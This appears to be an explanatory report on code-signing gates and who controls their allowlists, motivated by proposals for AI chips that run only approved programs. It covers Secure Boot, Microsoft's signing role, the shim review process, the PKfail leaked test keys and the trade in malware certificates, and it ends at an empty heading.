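# Who controls the list of permitted code: precedents for AI chips that refuse unapproved programs

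## How a chip refuses code and who can change its list

An execution gate is a check, in hardware or low-level software, that stops a program from running unless it meets a set condition. Phones, games consoles and most PCs have such gates. Some proposals for governing AI would put one in the chips that train and run large AI models, so that a chip would refuse any program that nobody had approved or proved safe. Someone would then have to decide which programs the chip accepts, as makers of ordinary computers have done for their own machines for decades.

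*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes a far-reaching version of the idea, in which powerful chips would run only programs that carry a mathematical proof that they meet a written set of requirements. The chip itself would check the proof and would not start a program without a valid one.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose that society would agree on safety standards roughly as it does for new drugs, where a company has to satisfy government-appointed experts. The law would require makers of powerful hardware to enforce the standards, and humans, with help from AI, would write them in formal language. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that "enormous work in the social design of contracts" remains ("contracts" are their word for the rules that the hardware enforces), and they worry about companies capturing their regulators. A chip can check whether a program meets a requirement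 but not whether the requirement is a good one, and whoever can rewrite the requirement can change what every such chip will run.

### From developer to device

Most existing gates check signatures instead of proofs. *Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency (NSA), divides code signing among a developer who writes the program, a signer who manages the keys, and a verifier, the component on the device that checks the signature. These roles can all belong to one company or be split among three unrelated parties.

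After the developer submits the file, the signer checks that the developer is authorized to request a signature, and may require a second person's approval. The signer's computer then reduces the file to a hash, a short string of bits computed from the entire file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash for small and large files alike. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) calls such a method secure because nobody can feasibly find a file that matches a given hash, or two different files with the same hash. There are $2^{256}$ possible hashes, about $10^{77}$, so it isn't feasible to find a match by trying files at random.

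Next comes the digital signature, a value that the signer computes from the hash and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. If $m$ is the file that the company signed and $m'$ the file that reached the device, then

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, H(m)), \qquad \mathrm{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, H(m'), s) \rightarrow \text{accept or reject}$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $s$ the signature. The device should get "accept" only if the two files have the same hash and $s$ came from the matching private key. The public key can be on a billboard for all it matters. The private key can't, and NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) makes the security of the whole system depend on keeping it secret.

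The device still needs to know whose public key to trust. Its maker could install the signer's key directly. More often, the device relies on a certificate authority (CA), which signs certificates, statements that link a public key to a named person or organisation. Another CA may certify the first one's key in the same way, and the chain ends at a root key, which the device trusts without further proof because somebody installed it there.

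A chain lets the root key's holder recover if a thief takes a key further down. As Cooper and colleagues explain, root keys generally sign only other certificates, so the holder can revoke the stolen key and certify a new one. The same paper advises against permanent root keys, because if someone steals the private half of a root that nobody can change, the device stays open to the thief for good. This is sound engineering, but it has a political consequence, because someone must have the authority to replace the root.

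The program now travels to the device along with its signature and certificates. The route makes no difference, and a memory stick from a stranger would do. On arrival a careful device goes through these steps:

1. It hashes the file that arrived.
2. It checks the signature against that hash, using the signer's public key.
3. It follows the certificates up to a root key it already holds, and checks that each is in date and meant for signing code.
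4. It looks for the program, the signer or the key on its denylist, which holds those it must refuse although it would otherwise accept them.
5. It compares the program's version number with the newest version it has on record.

If everything passes, the program runs. If anything fails, the device refuses it.

The allowlist is the set of programs, signers or keys that a gate accepts. It may hold thousands of individual hashes or a single root key. With a root key, the gate accepts everything that anyone with a certificate under that root has signed or will ever sign, and there may be no single person who knows everything it permits.

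The verifier is itself software, so somebody could replace it. To guard against this, phones start from a root of trust that the hardware protects, and each stage of start-up checks the next before handing over control. Android's *Verified Boot* extends this procedure to the whole operating system. For data too big to fit in memory at once, Android's *Use Verified Boot* describes a tree of hashes, which lets the phone check each piece as it loads against a single hash at the top.

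### A changed byte, a stolen key and an old version

If one byte of the program changes on the way to the device, the file's hash almost certainly changes too, the signature no longer matches, and the device refuses to run the program. Signatures handle this case best. But the signature check doesn't identify why the byte changed, so the device refuses the program whether the change came from a criminal's backdoor, a failing disk or the owner's own bug fix.

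A stolen private key is much worse, because the thief can sign any program, every step above will succeed, and the device will run it. The remedy is revocation, which means withdrawing an approval so that devices stop accepting the key or program. Revocation works only if the notice reaches the device, and Cooper and colleagues warn that some signing systems have only limited means of revoking anything. Revoking a key can also make devices reject every legitimate program the company signed with it. Time stamps from an independent service, which certify when each signature was made, reduce this problem by letting devices keep accepting programs signed before the theft.

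Suppose the company shipped version 4, found a dangerous flaw, and fixed it in version 5. Version 4 still has a valid signature, so an attacker who can reinstall it gets the flaw back. Rollback protection prevents this. The device records the newest version it has run, in storage where it can detect tampering, and refuses anything older. The signature must also cover the version number, or the attacker could edit it. Rollback protection also stops owners from returning to version 4 if they preferred it, for instance because version 5 removed a feature. In effect, whoever issues updates can put every earlier version on the denylist by raising the version number.

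All of this assumes that nobody can forge a signature without the private key, and discoveries in 2026 gave some reason to doubt that. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that one of the company's AI models had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was at risk. In early December, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their unreleased models had found the weaknesses (Constantin, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, 2026). The companies are withholding the methods and plan to move their own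 systems to new cryptography by mid-2027, a change they had earlier described as several years away (Ma, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, 2026).

Signatures are still usable, but a chip may stay in service for many years, and if it could never change its signature scheme, it would start accepting forgeries once somebody broke that scheme. So the scheme, like the root key, has to be replaceable, and somebody must have the authority to replace it.

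### Blocking and reporting

The mechanisms described so far block unapproved code. With remote attestation, a device instead sends another party a signed report of what software it is running. The report alone doesn't stop a program from running, but the recipient can act on it. For example, a bank might refuse to serve a phone whose report shows unapproved software, or an inspector might visit.

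Ordinary companies face a similar choice. Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015), in *Guide to Application Whitelisting* ("whitelist" is the older word for allowlist), distinguish an audit mode, which logs unlisted programs but lets them run, from an enforcement mode, which blocks them. They recommend starting with audit mode to find out what enforcing the list would break. An audit log stays with the machine's administrator, whereas an attestation goes to an outsider who may not trust the administrator. The trade-off is still much the same, because an error in reporting means somebody has to answer questions, while an error in blocking stops the machine from doing its job.

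### Four things "verified" can mean

People say that a device runs only "verified" code, and the word covers at least four different checks.

The weakest basis for approving a program is that the device recognizes its signer. A certificate ties the signing key to a named company, which helps a great deal in deciding whom to blame but involves no check of what the program does. Sedgewick and colleagues add that a device that trusts a publisher will accept all of its programs, wanted or not, including old versions with known flaws. The advantage is low upkeep, since the list changes only when a new publisher arrives or an existing one changes its key.

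"Verified" can also mean that somebody reviewed the program before signing it, as app stores do. The value of this review depends on the reviewer, who may miss problems or never look for them. A program may also behave quite differently after approval if it fetches new instructions. And the device can't distinguish a signature granted after a week of testing from one that an employee granted by mistake or for a bribe.

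A fixed list of hashes is far more precise, since it admits only particular files, but it doesn't ensure that those files should have been approved. One common way to build such a list is to scan a machine assumed to be clean and list every file on it, so any malware already there is approved too. Updates also require changes to the list, because a repaired program has a new hash. The device refuses the repaired version until someone adds its hash, and continues to accept the broken version until someone removes the old one. This is a lot of work for an organisation that patches its software every week.

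Finally, the program may come with a machine-checked proof that it meets certain requirements. Unlike the earlier methods, this lets the device check something about what the program will do. Proofs can be extremely hard to find but are easy to check, and Tegmark and Omohundro point to a proof checker only 300 lines long. In their scheme, AI may write the program and the proof but never the checker, and people need to understand only the checker and the requirements.

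A program can provably meet its requirements and still allow what they were meant to prevent. One of the paper's examples of an easy requirement is that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and a thief who logs in with a stolen password doesn't violate it. A proof also applies to a mathematical model of the hardware, and the physical chip may differ from that model. The paper lists bounding this error among the problems still to solve. A proof removes the need to trust the programmer, but whoever writes the requirements has as much power as before.

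### The powers behind the gate

Behind any of these checks there are people, and five powers settle what a gated device will run.

Holding the root key is the most basic form of control. Whoever has its private half, or can replace the public half on the device, decides which other signers the device will trust. For firmware, the low-level software that ships with hardware, Cooper and colleagues find that a single organisation typically controls the entire process, from writing the code to building the verifier.

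The power to admit programs is easier to divide, and the same paper describes several ways the industry has done so. Developers of device drivers, the programs that operate hardware components, usually get no signing key of their own. They send their code to a central authority, often the maker of the operating system, which decides whether to sign it. App stores likewise keep the keys that sign the apps. With ordinary desktop software, the developer holds the key and needs only a certificate from a certificate authority that the maker of the operating system trusts. The device's check looks almost the same whether developers need one company's approval for every release or only have to prove their identity from time to time.

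The same body can both admit programs to the list and revoke them. Revoking a program affects people differently from refusing a new one, because it stops something that already worked and that others may have come to depend on.

Overriding means letting a device's owner run code, or vouch for it, without anyone else's consent. The rules for phone makers in Android's *Device Integrity* require a phone to ask its user for physical confirmation before it unlocks the software that controls start-up, so that malware can't unlock it remotely. People disagree about whether owners should have this power. Cooper and colleagues list as a threat to a signing system that users can sometimes choose to trust signers who don't deserve it, though an owner locked out of their own machine would presumably see this differently.

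The party with formal authority over the allowlist doesn't always control it. In this report, "gatekeeper" means whoever can add programs to the allowlist or remove them in practice. If a government can order a company to sign programs or revoke them, the company holds the key, but the government is at least partly the gatekeeper. "Capture" means using the allowlist for the commercial or political interest of whoever controls or can pressure the gatekeeper, instead of for its stated purpose. This can happen even when the technology works correctly and every signature is valid.

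That is why the power to hear appeals matters, and cryptography does not provide a way to appeal. A refused program produces an error message. Rules outside the device entirely determine whether the program's author can learn the reason or get a decision from anyone other than the body that refused it. Tegmark and Omohundro come closest to building such rules into the device, with higher-level contracts that could set a voting procedure for changing lower-level ones, though somebody would still have to decide who can vote.

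## How Microsoft came to approve what boots on most PCs

On most PCs, Microsoft decides which programs may start the machine, even if another company built the PC and its owner doesn't want Windows. Debian (2026), a project that packages and distributes the Linux operating system, reports that Microsoft's certificates are in "just about every" PC with an x86 processor, the usual kind in desktops and laptops. Debian's developers call Microsoft a gatekeeper and say its role is "very unpopular in some quarters". Microsoft gained this role through its own rules for certifying Windows 8 PCs and a decision by Linux developers in 2012 to work within those rules, not through a law or technical standard.

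Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts a PC, is part of UEFI (Unified Extensible Firmware Interface), the PC firmware standard that replaced BIOS. When someone switches on a PC, the firmware runs first and starts a boot loader, a small program that loads the operating system. With Secure Boot on, the firmware blocks any boot loader that lacks a trusted signature. This is meant to keep out malware that would otherwise load before the operating system and its defences.

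### The keys in the firmware

The firmware stores two kinds of key and two lists. Red Hat, which sells a Linux distribution to businesses, describes a hierarchy in which each level approves changes to the one below:

| Item | What it does | Who can sign a change to it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key (PK) | Approves changes to the key exchange keys. A machine has only one. | The holder of the current PK, normally the manufacturer |
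| Key exchange key (KEK) | Approves changes to the two databases. A machine can have several. | The holder of the PK |
| Allowed database (db) | The allowlist, mainly certificates of signers that the firmware accepts | The holder of any KEK |
| Forbidden database (dbx) | The denylist, with revoked certificates and the hashes of particular programs | The holder of any KEK |

If a boot loader has two signatures, one from a key in db and one from a key in dbx, the firmware refuses it.

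The platform key is formally the most powerful of these, and removing it turns Secure Boot off. But anyone who holds a key exchange key can make routine changes to the lists. The instructions for Microsoft's *Secure Boot Logo Test*, part of Windows 8 certification, call for a PC with Microsoft's keys both among the key exchange keys and in the allowed database. So Microsoft can sign an addition to either list on a certified PC, and the firmware will accept it without further approval from the manufacturer. The manufacturer could use the platform key to remove Microsoft's keys, but it would then have trouble selling the PC with Windows on it.

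Red Hat's *Secure Boot Certificate Changes in 2026* shows the allowlist from a VMware virtual machine. The list has six certificates, two belonging to VMware and four to Microsoft. No Linux distributor has a certificate on it, but Linux still boots because one of Microsoft's certificates covers software from other developers.

### Whose key vouches for a Linux PC

The program that Microsoft signs for Linux distributors is a small boot loader called shim. Matthew Garrett, who helped to build it for Fedora, a free distribution that Red Hat sponsors, described the design on his blog in 2012. On a PC running Fedora or a similar distribution, start-up goes like this:

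1. The firmware checks shim's signature against its allowed database. Microsoft's key vouches for shim.
2. Shim checks the main boot loader, usually a program called GRUB. The distribution's key vouches for GRUB, and shim has a copy of the public half built in.
3. The same kind of check, again with the distribution's key, covers the kernel, the core of the operating system.
4. The kernel checks its modules, which are add-ons such as device drivers. The distribution's key vouches for most of them, and another supplier can provide a key for the owner to install.

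As Garrett explains, the developers didn't want to get a new signature from Microsoft every time they updated the kernel. With shim, they need Microsoft's signature only when shim itself changes, and can sign everything else themselves.

This means Microsoft's one signature covers a great deal of software that Microsoft will never see. If a distribution signed a kernel that would load anything, malware authors could use that kernel to get past Secure Boot on other people's PCs, including those running Windows. Fedora therefore restricted its kernel so that ordinary programs lost direct access to the hardware and modules needed a signature. Ubuntu, another popular distribution, didn't require signed modules at the time. A reader of Garrett's blog asked why Microsoft wouldn't revoke Ubuntu's approval for this, and a Fedora developer replied that it would, but only once somebody exploited the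 gap.

### Why Linux developers accepted Microsoft's signature

The guide *Managing EFI Boot Loaders for Linux* points out that under the UEFI specification alone, an organisation could use Secure Boot without Microsoft by signing its own boot loaders and locking out everything else. But Microsoft required PCs certified for Windows 8 to ship with Secure Boot on, so each one needed a key that would let Windows boot.

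In 2011 Garrett saw two ways for manufacturers to comply. They could all install Microsoft's public key, or each could install its own key and sign the copy of Windows that came with the PC. With separate keys, a customer couldn't have installed a boxed copy of Windows, or moved to a new version unless the manufacturer signed that too. Garrett thought manufacturers were more likely to install Microsoft's key, and they did.

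Linux distributors had no comparable power over manufacturers. OSnews' *Microsoft Responds to Secure Boot* quotes Garrett's complaint that Red Hat, Canonical (the company behind Ubuntu) and even the makers of PC components couldn't ensure that every PC maker installed their keys.

If Fedora had managed to get its own key into every x86 machine, its developers would have had an advantage over smaller distributions that lacked the same contacts, and they would have had to protect a much more dangerous key. Garrett (2012) noted on Fedora's mailing list that the project's existing keys mattered only to people who had chosen to install Fedora. Attackers would try much harder to steal a key that affected every x86 user.

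A shared key for all Linux distributions would have avoided the favouritism. A reader proposed one in the comments on *Fedora, secure boot, and an insecure future* (2012), an article on the Linux news site LWN. Garrett replied that the keys would cost nothing, but that somebody would have to persuade every manufacturer to include them. Whoever ran a signing service would also have to check applicants' identities, guard the keys and handle revocation, which was "likely to cost rather a lot". Nobody volunteered to pay for this, and Microsoft was going to do most of it anyway for Windows.

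Fedora chose Microsoft's signing service for a one-time fee of $99. In the announcement, Garrett called this "probably the least worst" option because it would work on the widest range of hardware and give Fedora no special privileges over other distributions (quoted on the mailing list in Edward M, 2012, *Need more info*).

Some in the community thought Garrett had set the wrong goal. He argued on the mailing list that Fedora could boot on all hardware sold only by using Microsoft's key or by forcing Microsoft to change its rules, which he considered impossible. Seth (2012) answered that booting on all hardware wasn't the point, and that Red Hat and others should work to make PCs without the restriction viable. Fedora's governing board thought it unwise to rely only on a competitor's cooperation, according to Fedora's *F18 Feature*, a record of the board's deliberations. One of the two conditions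 it offered for approving the plan was an installation image that would boot with Secure Boot on and Microsoft's key absent.

The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which campaigns for users' freedom to run and modify software, had two main objections. Sullivan (2012), in *Free Software Foundation recommendations for free operating system distributions considering Secure Boot*, first pointed out that users would have to trust Microsoft in order to boot the official version of Fedora. The signing format then allowed only one signature per program, so an owner who removed Microsoft's key could no longer boot Fedora without turning Secure Boot off. Sullivan also objected to Fedora's suggestion that other developers join Microsoft's programme. Besides paying the $99, they would have to sign half a dozen contracts, provide notarized proof of identity and a credit card, and agree to receive targeted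 advertisements from Microsoft. Sullivan wanted distributions to help users install their own keys instead, but conceded that this would take extra steps on most computers.

The first objection is now slightly weaker. Red Hat's current shim has three signatures, two from Microsoft and one from Red Hat, so an owner could in principle install Red Hat's certificate and remove Microsoft's. But Microsoft also signs the firmware on many plug-in components, such as graphics cards, and Red Hat warns that this hardware won't work properly if the owner revokes the Microsoft certificate used to verify its firmware.

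Garrett and the FSF agreed on more than their argument suggests. In *Management of UEFI secure booting* (2011), Garrett called Secure Boot "a valuable feature" and agreed with the FSF that the basic issue was whether users could manage their own keys. They disagreed mostly about the default for the many people who would never open a firmware menu. A Microsoft signature made Linux work for these people, who would not have used a right to install their own keys.

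### Who reviews shim

At first, a developer who wanted a signature had to prove their identity, open an account, accept the contracts and submit the file. Microsoft has since handed the technical review to outsiders. In *Clavis LSM*, a discussion among Linux security developers, Bottomley (2025) describes this review as an independent process under a group of open-source maintainers, and points out that Microsoft must also submit the shim for its own Linux distribution to them.

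Applications are public. Under the *shim review* instructions, an applicant fills in a form on the code-sharing site GitHub and attaches the exact file to be signed, the build logs and any certificates reviewers may need. An older version of the form, *ISSUE TEMPLATE*, also asks which organisation wants the signature, for what product, and how to rebuild the file from source code.

The recipe matters because it connects the file to code that people can read. The *reviewer guidelines* tell reviewers to investigate any difference between the submitted file and their own build, confirm that the source comes from the official shim project, and check that the applicant has explained every change. Changes from people the project doesn't know need extra care. Reviewers also examine the certificate that the applicant wants to build in, because it determines what shim accepts. If they are satisfied,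 they label the application "accepted".

The reviewers warn applicants that they know only two boot loaders well, GRUB and systemd-boot, and only on Linux, so anyone using something else should expect more work. *Secure Boot* (Nagy, 2026), a talk at a Linux conference in Prague in October, was devoted to the difficulties the review process creates for both applicants and reviewers.

Microsoft still has the private key and sets its own conditions. The post *UEFI Secure Boot / Shim / HSM* on the forum of Rocky Linux, another distribution, summarizes them. An applicant needs an account with Microsoft and an "extended validation" certificate, which is available only to a verifiable legal entity, such as a company, a foundation or a person with a registered business. Only trusted staff may handle the applicant's signing keys. The shim must also have passed the outside review.

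A PC's firmware checks for Microsoft's signature, not the reviewers' "accepted" label. It would start a shim that Microsoft had signed but the reviewers had never seen, and refuse one that they had accepted but Microsoft had declined to sign. Microsoft can also block a shim after signing it, by signing an addition to the forbidden database. The reviewers have influence as long as Microsoft follows their advice, which it seems to do routinely. Even specialists can be wrong about who makes the rules, though. Bottomley was correcting another developer, who believed that Microsoft had always required certain kernel restrictions before it would sign a shim.

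### One rule for PCs and another for ARM devices

The Windows 8 certification rules of December 2011, quoted in Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 8 Secure Boot ARM Hardware* (2012), required ordinary PCs to let anyone physically present turn off Secure Boot in the firmware settings, without the private half of the platform key. The rules also forbade any way for software to turn it off during or after start-up, so that malware couldn't disable it.

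Owners could also leave the signature check on and change the list of permitted code. The rules defined a "custom" mode in which someone at the machine could add signatures for other operating systems (Williamson, 2012, *Microsoft confirms UEFI fears, locks down ARM devices*). Sullivan observed that an owner could delete Microsoft's key and have a PC that would not boot Windows.

The firmware menus varied and could be awkward to use. Microsoft's *Secure Boot Overview* said that only the manufacturer could edit a PC's Secure Boot database, which gave owners little reason to look for the setting. The developers of the SUSE distribution designed a way to avoid the menus, and shim adopted it. The owner picks a key from within Linux and sets a password. At the next restart, shim stops and offers to enrol the key, and the owner must accept and re-enter the password. If nobody responds, the PC starts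 as usual without adding the key. Shim stores enrolled keys in its own list, which the operating system can't directly modify, and from then on accepts whatever the owner signs with that key. A similar procedure lets kernel developers turn off shim's checks, so that they don't have to sign every experimental kernel they build.

But on devices with ARM processors, the kind in most phones and tablets, the same certification document forbade the custom mode and required manufacturers to make Secure Boot impossible to disable. Williamson, writing for the Software Freedom Law Center, called this an effective ban on most alternative operating systems. The centre had warned the US Copyright Office a month earlier that makers of operating systems would use Secure Boot against competitors. Sullivan added that Microsoft had previously said its Windows 8 programme wouldn't block other systems.

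Fedora decided not to support Secure Boot on ARM. Garrett explained that the developers didn't want to support machines whose owners had no guarantee of being able to run what they liked, and that they couldn't count on ARM devices having the Microsoft certificate that covers third-party software.

On both kinds of device, a few lines in a certification document decided whether the owner could override Secure Boot, and Microsoft could rewrite those lines. It did so for Windows 10. OSnews' *Windows 10 to make the Secure Boot alt OS lock out a reality* reported that Microsoft no longer required manufacturers to include an off switch for Secure Boot on certified PCs, though they still could. On ARM, the change has partly gone the other way. Red Hat now supports Secure Boot on 64-bit ARM machines, and Debian reports that quite a lot of these machines include Microsoft's certificates.

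### A complaint to the European Commission

In 2012, members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, about the Windows 8 rules. Joaquín Almunia, the competition commissioner, replied in January 2013 that the Commission had no evidence of a violation. His reply (Almunia 2013, *Parliamentary question*) relied in particular on the understanding that manufacturers "can decide" to let users disable Secure Boot.

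That March, Hispalinux, a Spanish association of 8,000 Linux users and developers, filed a formal complaint with the European Commission. In the 14-page document, Hispalinux called Secure Boot an "obstruction mechanism" that forced users to seek keys from Microsoft before they could install another operating system, according to iTnews' *Linux users file EU complaint against Microsoft*. TechNewsWorld's *Linux Devs Take Win 8 Secure Boot Complaint to EC* noted that the complaint came less than three weeks after the Commission fined Microsoft US$730 million for breaking an agreement to offer users a choice of web browsers.

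Microsoft argued that Secure Boot protected users from malware and that other operating systems could get signatures too. The Commission's earlier view also supported Microsoft, and it had become firmer. The H's *Secure Boot complaint filed against Microsoft* quotes a version of that view in which manufacturers "are required to give" users the option to disable Secure Boot. This accurately described the Windows 8 rules for PCs, and it answered the complaint better than saying that manufacturers were free to decide.

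ID.nl's *Fresh antitrust complaint about Windows Secure Boot* revisited the case after the Windows 10 rules dropped that requirement. Microsoft had formally responded in early 2014, and Hispalinux had immediately sent a rebuttal but heard nothing back. The association's spokesperson said it would reactivate the case and add the new rules as evidence. Microsoft pointed to Almunia's statement, which predated both the complaint and the change. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the case and couldn't say when it would finish. It appears never to have issued a final decision.

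The complaint therefore didn't establish whether the arrangement was lawful, but it showed how much the Commission's initial comfort depended on the off-switch, a safeguard that Microsoft controlled. The complaint had been pending for about two years when Microsoft withdrew that safeguard, with no ruling that might have kept it in place.

### Manufacturers and the test keys

Although Microsoft approves what boots on most PCs, manufacturers hold the platform key, and some have protected it very badly. In July 2024 the firmware security company Binarly disclosed that hundreds of computer models had shipped with a platform key meant only for testing. Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) traces the problem through the supply chain. One company writes the basic firmware and includes a sample key, other companies adapt the firmware, and someone along the way is supposed to replace the sample with their own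 secret key, but often nobody did. SecurityWeek's *PKfail Vulnerability Allows Secure Boot Bypass on Hundreds of Computer Models* identifies the exposed key as a default from American Megatrends International (AMI), a major firmware supplier.

The private half of that key had leaked. An attacker who had it could approve changes further down the hierarchy and make Secure Boot accept malware as properly authorized. Microsoft's review of boot loaders could not prevent this, because the platform key ranks above Microsoft's keys.

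Binarly first counted 513 affected models. Candid.Technology's *PKfail flaw now affects 972 devices and 791 firmware* reports that the count later rose to 972, and the number of known test keys to 20. Binarly also set up a free service to check firmware that people uploaded, and found an untrusted platform key in 791 of 10,095 different images, or just under 8%. (The company gives 8.5%, which is the ratio of bad images to good ones.) People chose what to upload, so the share among all PCs could be quite different. The affected products included laptops, servers, medical devices, cash machines and voting machines.

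The usual remedy was a firmware update from the manufacturer that had shipped the test key. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the response to security flaws, also pointed owners to a tool that Microsoft and its partners had released for replacing the platform key.

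## What a code-signing identity check proves

Most Windows programs are admitted by identity, meaning that a certificate authority checks only who the developer is. They don't get the outside source code review that Linux boot loaders go through before Microsoft signs them.

### A certificate for an ordinary program

Suppose a small company wants to publish a Windows program. It applies to a commercial CA, such as DigiCert or Sectigo, which must verify that the company is what it claims to be. Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026), the evidence can include government company registers, independent business databases, and letters from lawyers or accountants. An "extended validation" (EV) certificate, which shim applicants need, requires stricter vetting.

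Since June 2023 the company has had to keep its private key in a tamper-resistant device, such as a USB token, which makes the key much harder to copy. A certificate issued since March 2026 is valid for at most 460 days. During that time the company can sign any number of programs, and the certificate authority normally sees none of them.

On the customer's PC, Windows checks the signature and may show the publisher's name. For ordinary Windows programs, a signature mostly reduces warnings. Unsigned programs can usually still run, though Windows may show an alarming warning. According to *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Kwon and colleagues, 2018), Windows 10 also warned people about validly signed programs if neither the program nor the certificate had a track record, while EV certificates started with a good reputation.

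The CA/Browser Forum is an industry body of certificate authorities (CAs) and software makers. Its members drafted the code-signing rules between 2013 and 2015, and the Forum voted on adopting them in 2019. According to the Forum's *Ballot CSC-1*, a DigiCert employee proposed the motion, and Microsoft and Sectigo employees endorsed it. So companies that sell certificates helped decide how carefully they must check their own customers.

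The rules have force mainly because operating system makers can stop trusting a CA that ignores them. Microsoft told CAs to follow an early version starting in February 2017. *Certified Malware* examined the policies of the ten largest code-signing CAs that year and found only one that followed it.

The Forum defines "Suspect Code" to include malware and programs with serious vulnerabilities, and a CA that learns a customer has signed such code must investigate. But the CA never receives the program, so it usually learns of the problem from someone else's complaint.

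### A driver and Microsoft's portal

A malicious kernel driver can take over the whole machine, so Microsoft signs kernel drivers itself. Since version 1607 of Windows 10, Windows has refused new kernel drivers without a signature from Microsoft's developer portal, apart from some exceptions in Microsoft's *Driver Signing Policy*. The full procedure, as Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* and related instructions describe it, goes like this:

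1. The developer buys an EV certificate from a commercial CA and uses it to register with the portal.
2. The developer runs Microsoft's lab tests for that type of device.
3. The developer signs the driver with their own certificate and uploads it with the test results.
4. Microsoft scans the driver for malware and, if satisfied, adds its own signature.
5. The developer distributes the driver through Windows Update or a website.

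Microsoft's driver-signing process checks much more than the developer's name, but it still starts with an identity certificate from a commercial certificate authority (CA). Microsoft's tests cover reliability, compatibility, power use and some security requirements, and would catch many bad drivers. A driver that works perfectly but spies on its user is harder to catch, and detecting it depends mostly on the malware scan.

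Attestation signing is a lighter route that skips the lab tests. Microsoft says its signature then indicates that Windows trusts the driver, but gives "no assurances about compatibility or functionality". *Attestation signing of Windows device driver*, a developer's guide on billauer.co.il, reports that the signed driver typically came back in about ten minutes. Microsoft now offers this route only for testing and won't send such drivers to ordinary customers through Windows Update.

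Microsoft has disclosed several times that it signed malicious drivers. In June 2021 it acknowledged that somebody had submitted such drivers through its hardware programme and distributed them to gamers in China. In December 2022 it reported that several developer accounts had submitted malicious drivers to get them signed, and that attackers had used such drivers on machines where they already had administrator rights. It suspended the accounts and blocked the drivers, but had to make a similar disclosure in July 2023. The people behind these accounts had passed the identity check, and whatever inspection followed had not stopped their drivers from being signed.

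In the theft from Nvidia, which makes graphics and AI chips, the identity was genuine. In early 2022 hackers broke into the company and leaked two of its code-signing certificates and their private keys, and malware with Nvidia's signature soon appeared. Both certificates had expired, but Windows would still load drivers signed with them. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the theft among the notable breaches of code signing, along with Stuxnet, the 2010 sabotage program signed with stolen keys.

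Windows accepted old driver signatures of this kind because of a programme from the early 2000s that let developers get certificates from commercial CAs and sign drivers themselves. In the Microsoft announcement *Advancing Windows driver security*, Waxman (2026) concedes that the programme offered "zero assurances" about the security of the code, and that leaving the keys with driver authors led to abuse and theft. Microsoft closed the programme in 2021 and all its certificates have since expired, but Windows went on trusting many of the drivers.

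An update in April 2026 began to end that trust. Windows now blocks old drivers unless they are on an allowlist of reputable ones, which Microsoft compiled from two years of data on the drivers people's machines were loading. Each PC first monitors drivers without blocking them for at least 100 hours and three restarts. If it detects a driver it would block, the count starts again, so a PC that depends on such a driver may never begin blocking. Organisations that control their machines' platform key or key exchange key can also approve their own private drivers.

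Microsoft stopped trusting the old drivers by default about five years after closing the programme, and the exceptions remain. Too many people needed those drivers for Microsoft to block them all immediately.

### How malware got valid signatures

Kim and colleagues made the first systematic study of how malware came to have valid signatures. They started from antivirus reports on 10.9 million computers and found about a million suspicious files with some kind of signature. After removing adware and similar unwanted programs, they kept only files that at least 20 antivirus products had flagged. This left 325 pieces of malware, of which 189 had correct signatures from 111 certificates. The strict threshold made the sample smaller but less likely to include harmless files. A threshold of five products would have given a sample of 1,136.

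To find out how the attackers got each certificate, the team looked at what else had been signed with it. If this included harmless programs, they inferred that somebody had stolen an honest developer's key. If they found only malware, they suspected that a CA had issued the certificate to an impostor, and they searched company directories to see whether the named company existed.

By this method, 72 of the 111 certificates involved stolen keys. Another 22 bore the names of impersonated companies or people, including a Korean delivery service, and five belonged to shell companies. Three had signed malware because a virus had infected the developers' machines. The team wrote to 23 publishers whose keys seemed to be stolen. Eight replied, and five of those hadn't known of the apparent theft. One said all its developers had access to the machines that stored the keys.

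In roughly two thirds of the cases, the CA had probably identified an honest company correctly, and the company later lost control of its key. An identity check establishes who received the certificate, but it can't establish who is using it now.

### The trade in certificates

A year later, Kozák and colleagues found a different pattern when they searched 28 underground forums. They identified four leading sellers of certificates. Those active in 2017 asked $350 to $500 for a standard certificate and $1,600 to $3,000 for an EV one. All four claimed to get newly issued certificates from CAs and to sell each to only one customer. Some offered a cheap or free replacement if antivirus companies blocked a certificate too soon. One seller opened an online shop, and the researchers checked its stock every five minutes for 104 days. In that time, it sold 41 certificates for $16,150.

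Sellers on criminal forums may lie about their stock, so the researchers tested the claim. They collected 14,221 correctly signed malware samples, which used 1,163 certificates. Trusted timestamps showed when 603 of these certificates were used to sign malware. About 45% of the 603 were used this way within a month of issue. Thieves should be about equally likely to take a key at any point in a certificate's life, so the large spike in the first month suggests that criminals were getting certificates directly.

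The team also found five certificates that matched the shop's goods. All came from the same CA, named British companies, and had issue dates on which the shop had received new stock from that CA, which happened on only 9 of the 104 days. If the dates had nothing to do with each other, the chance of all five matching would be

$$\left(\frac{9}{104}\right)^5 \approx 0.0005\%$$

This estimate assumes that CAs issue certificates equally often on every day of the week, which is doubtful. Even if the CA worked only on weekdays, the chance would rise only to about 0.0025%. The companies named in the certificates were young, some only about a month older than their certificates, and none seemed to be mainly a software business.

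Kozák and colleagues also noticed that some criminals had begun signing harmless programs first, to build a good reputation with Windows. This was a problem for the earlier method, because a mixture of harmless and malicious files no longer showed that somebody had stolen the key.

### Measurements from 2026

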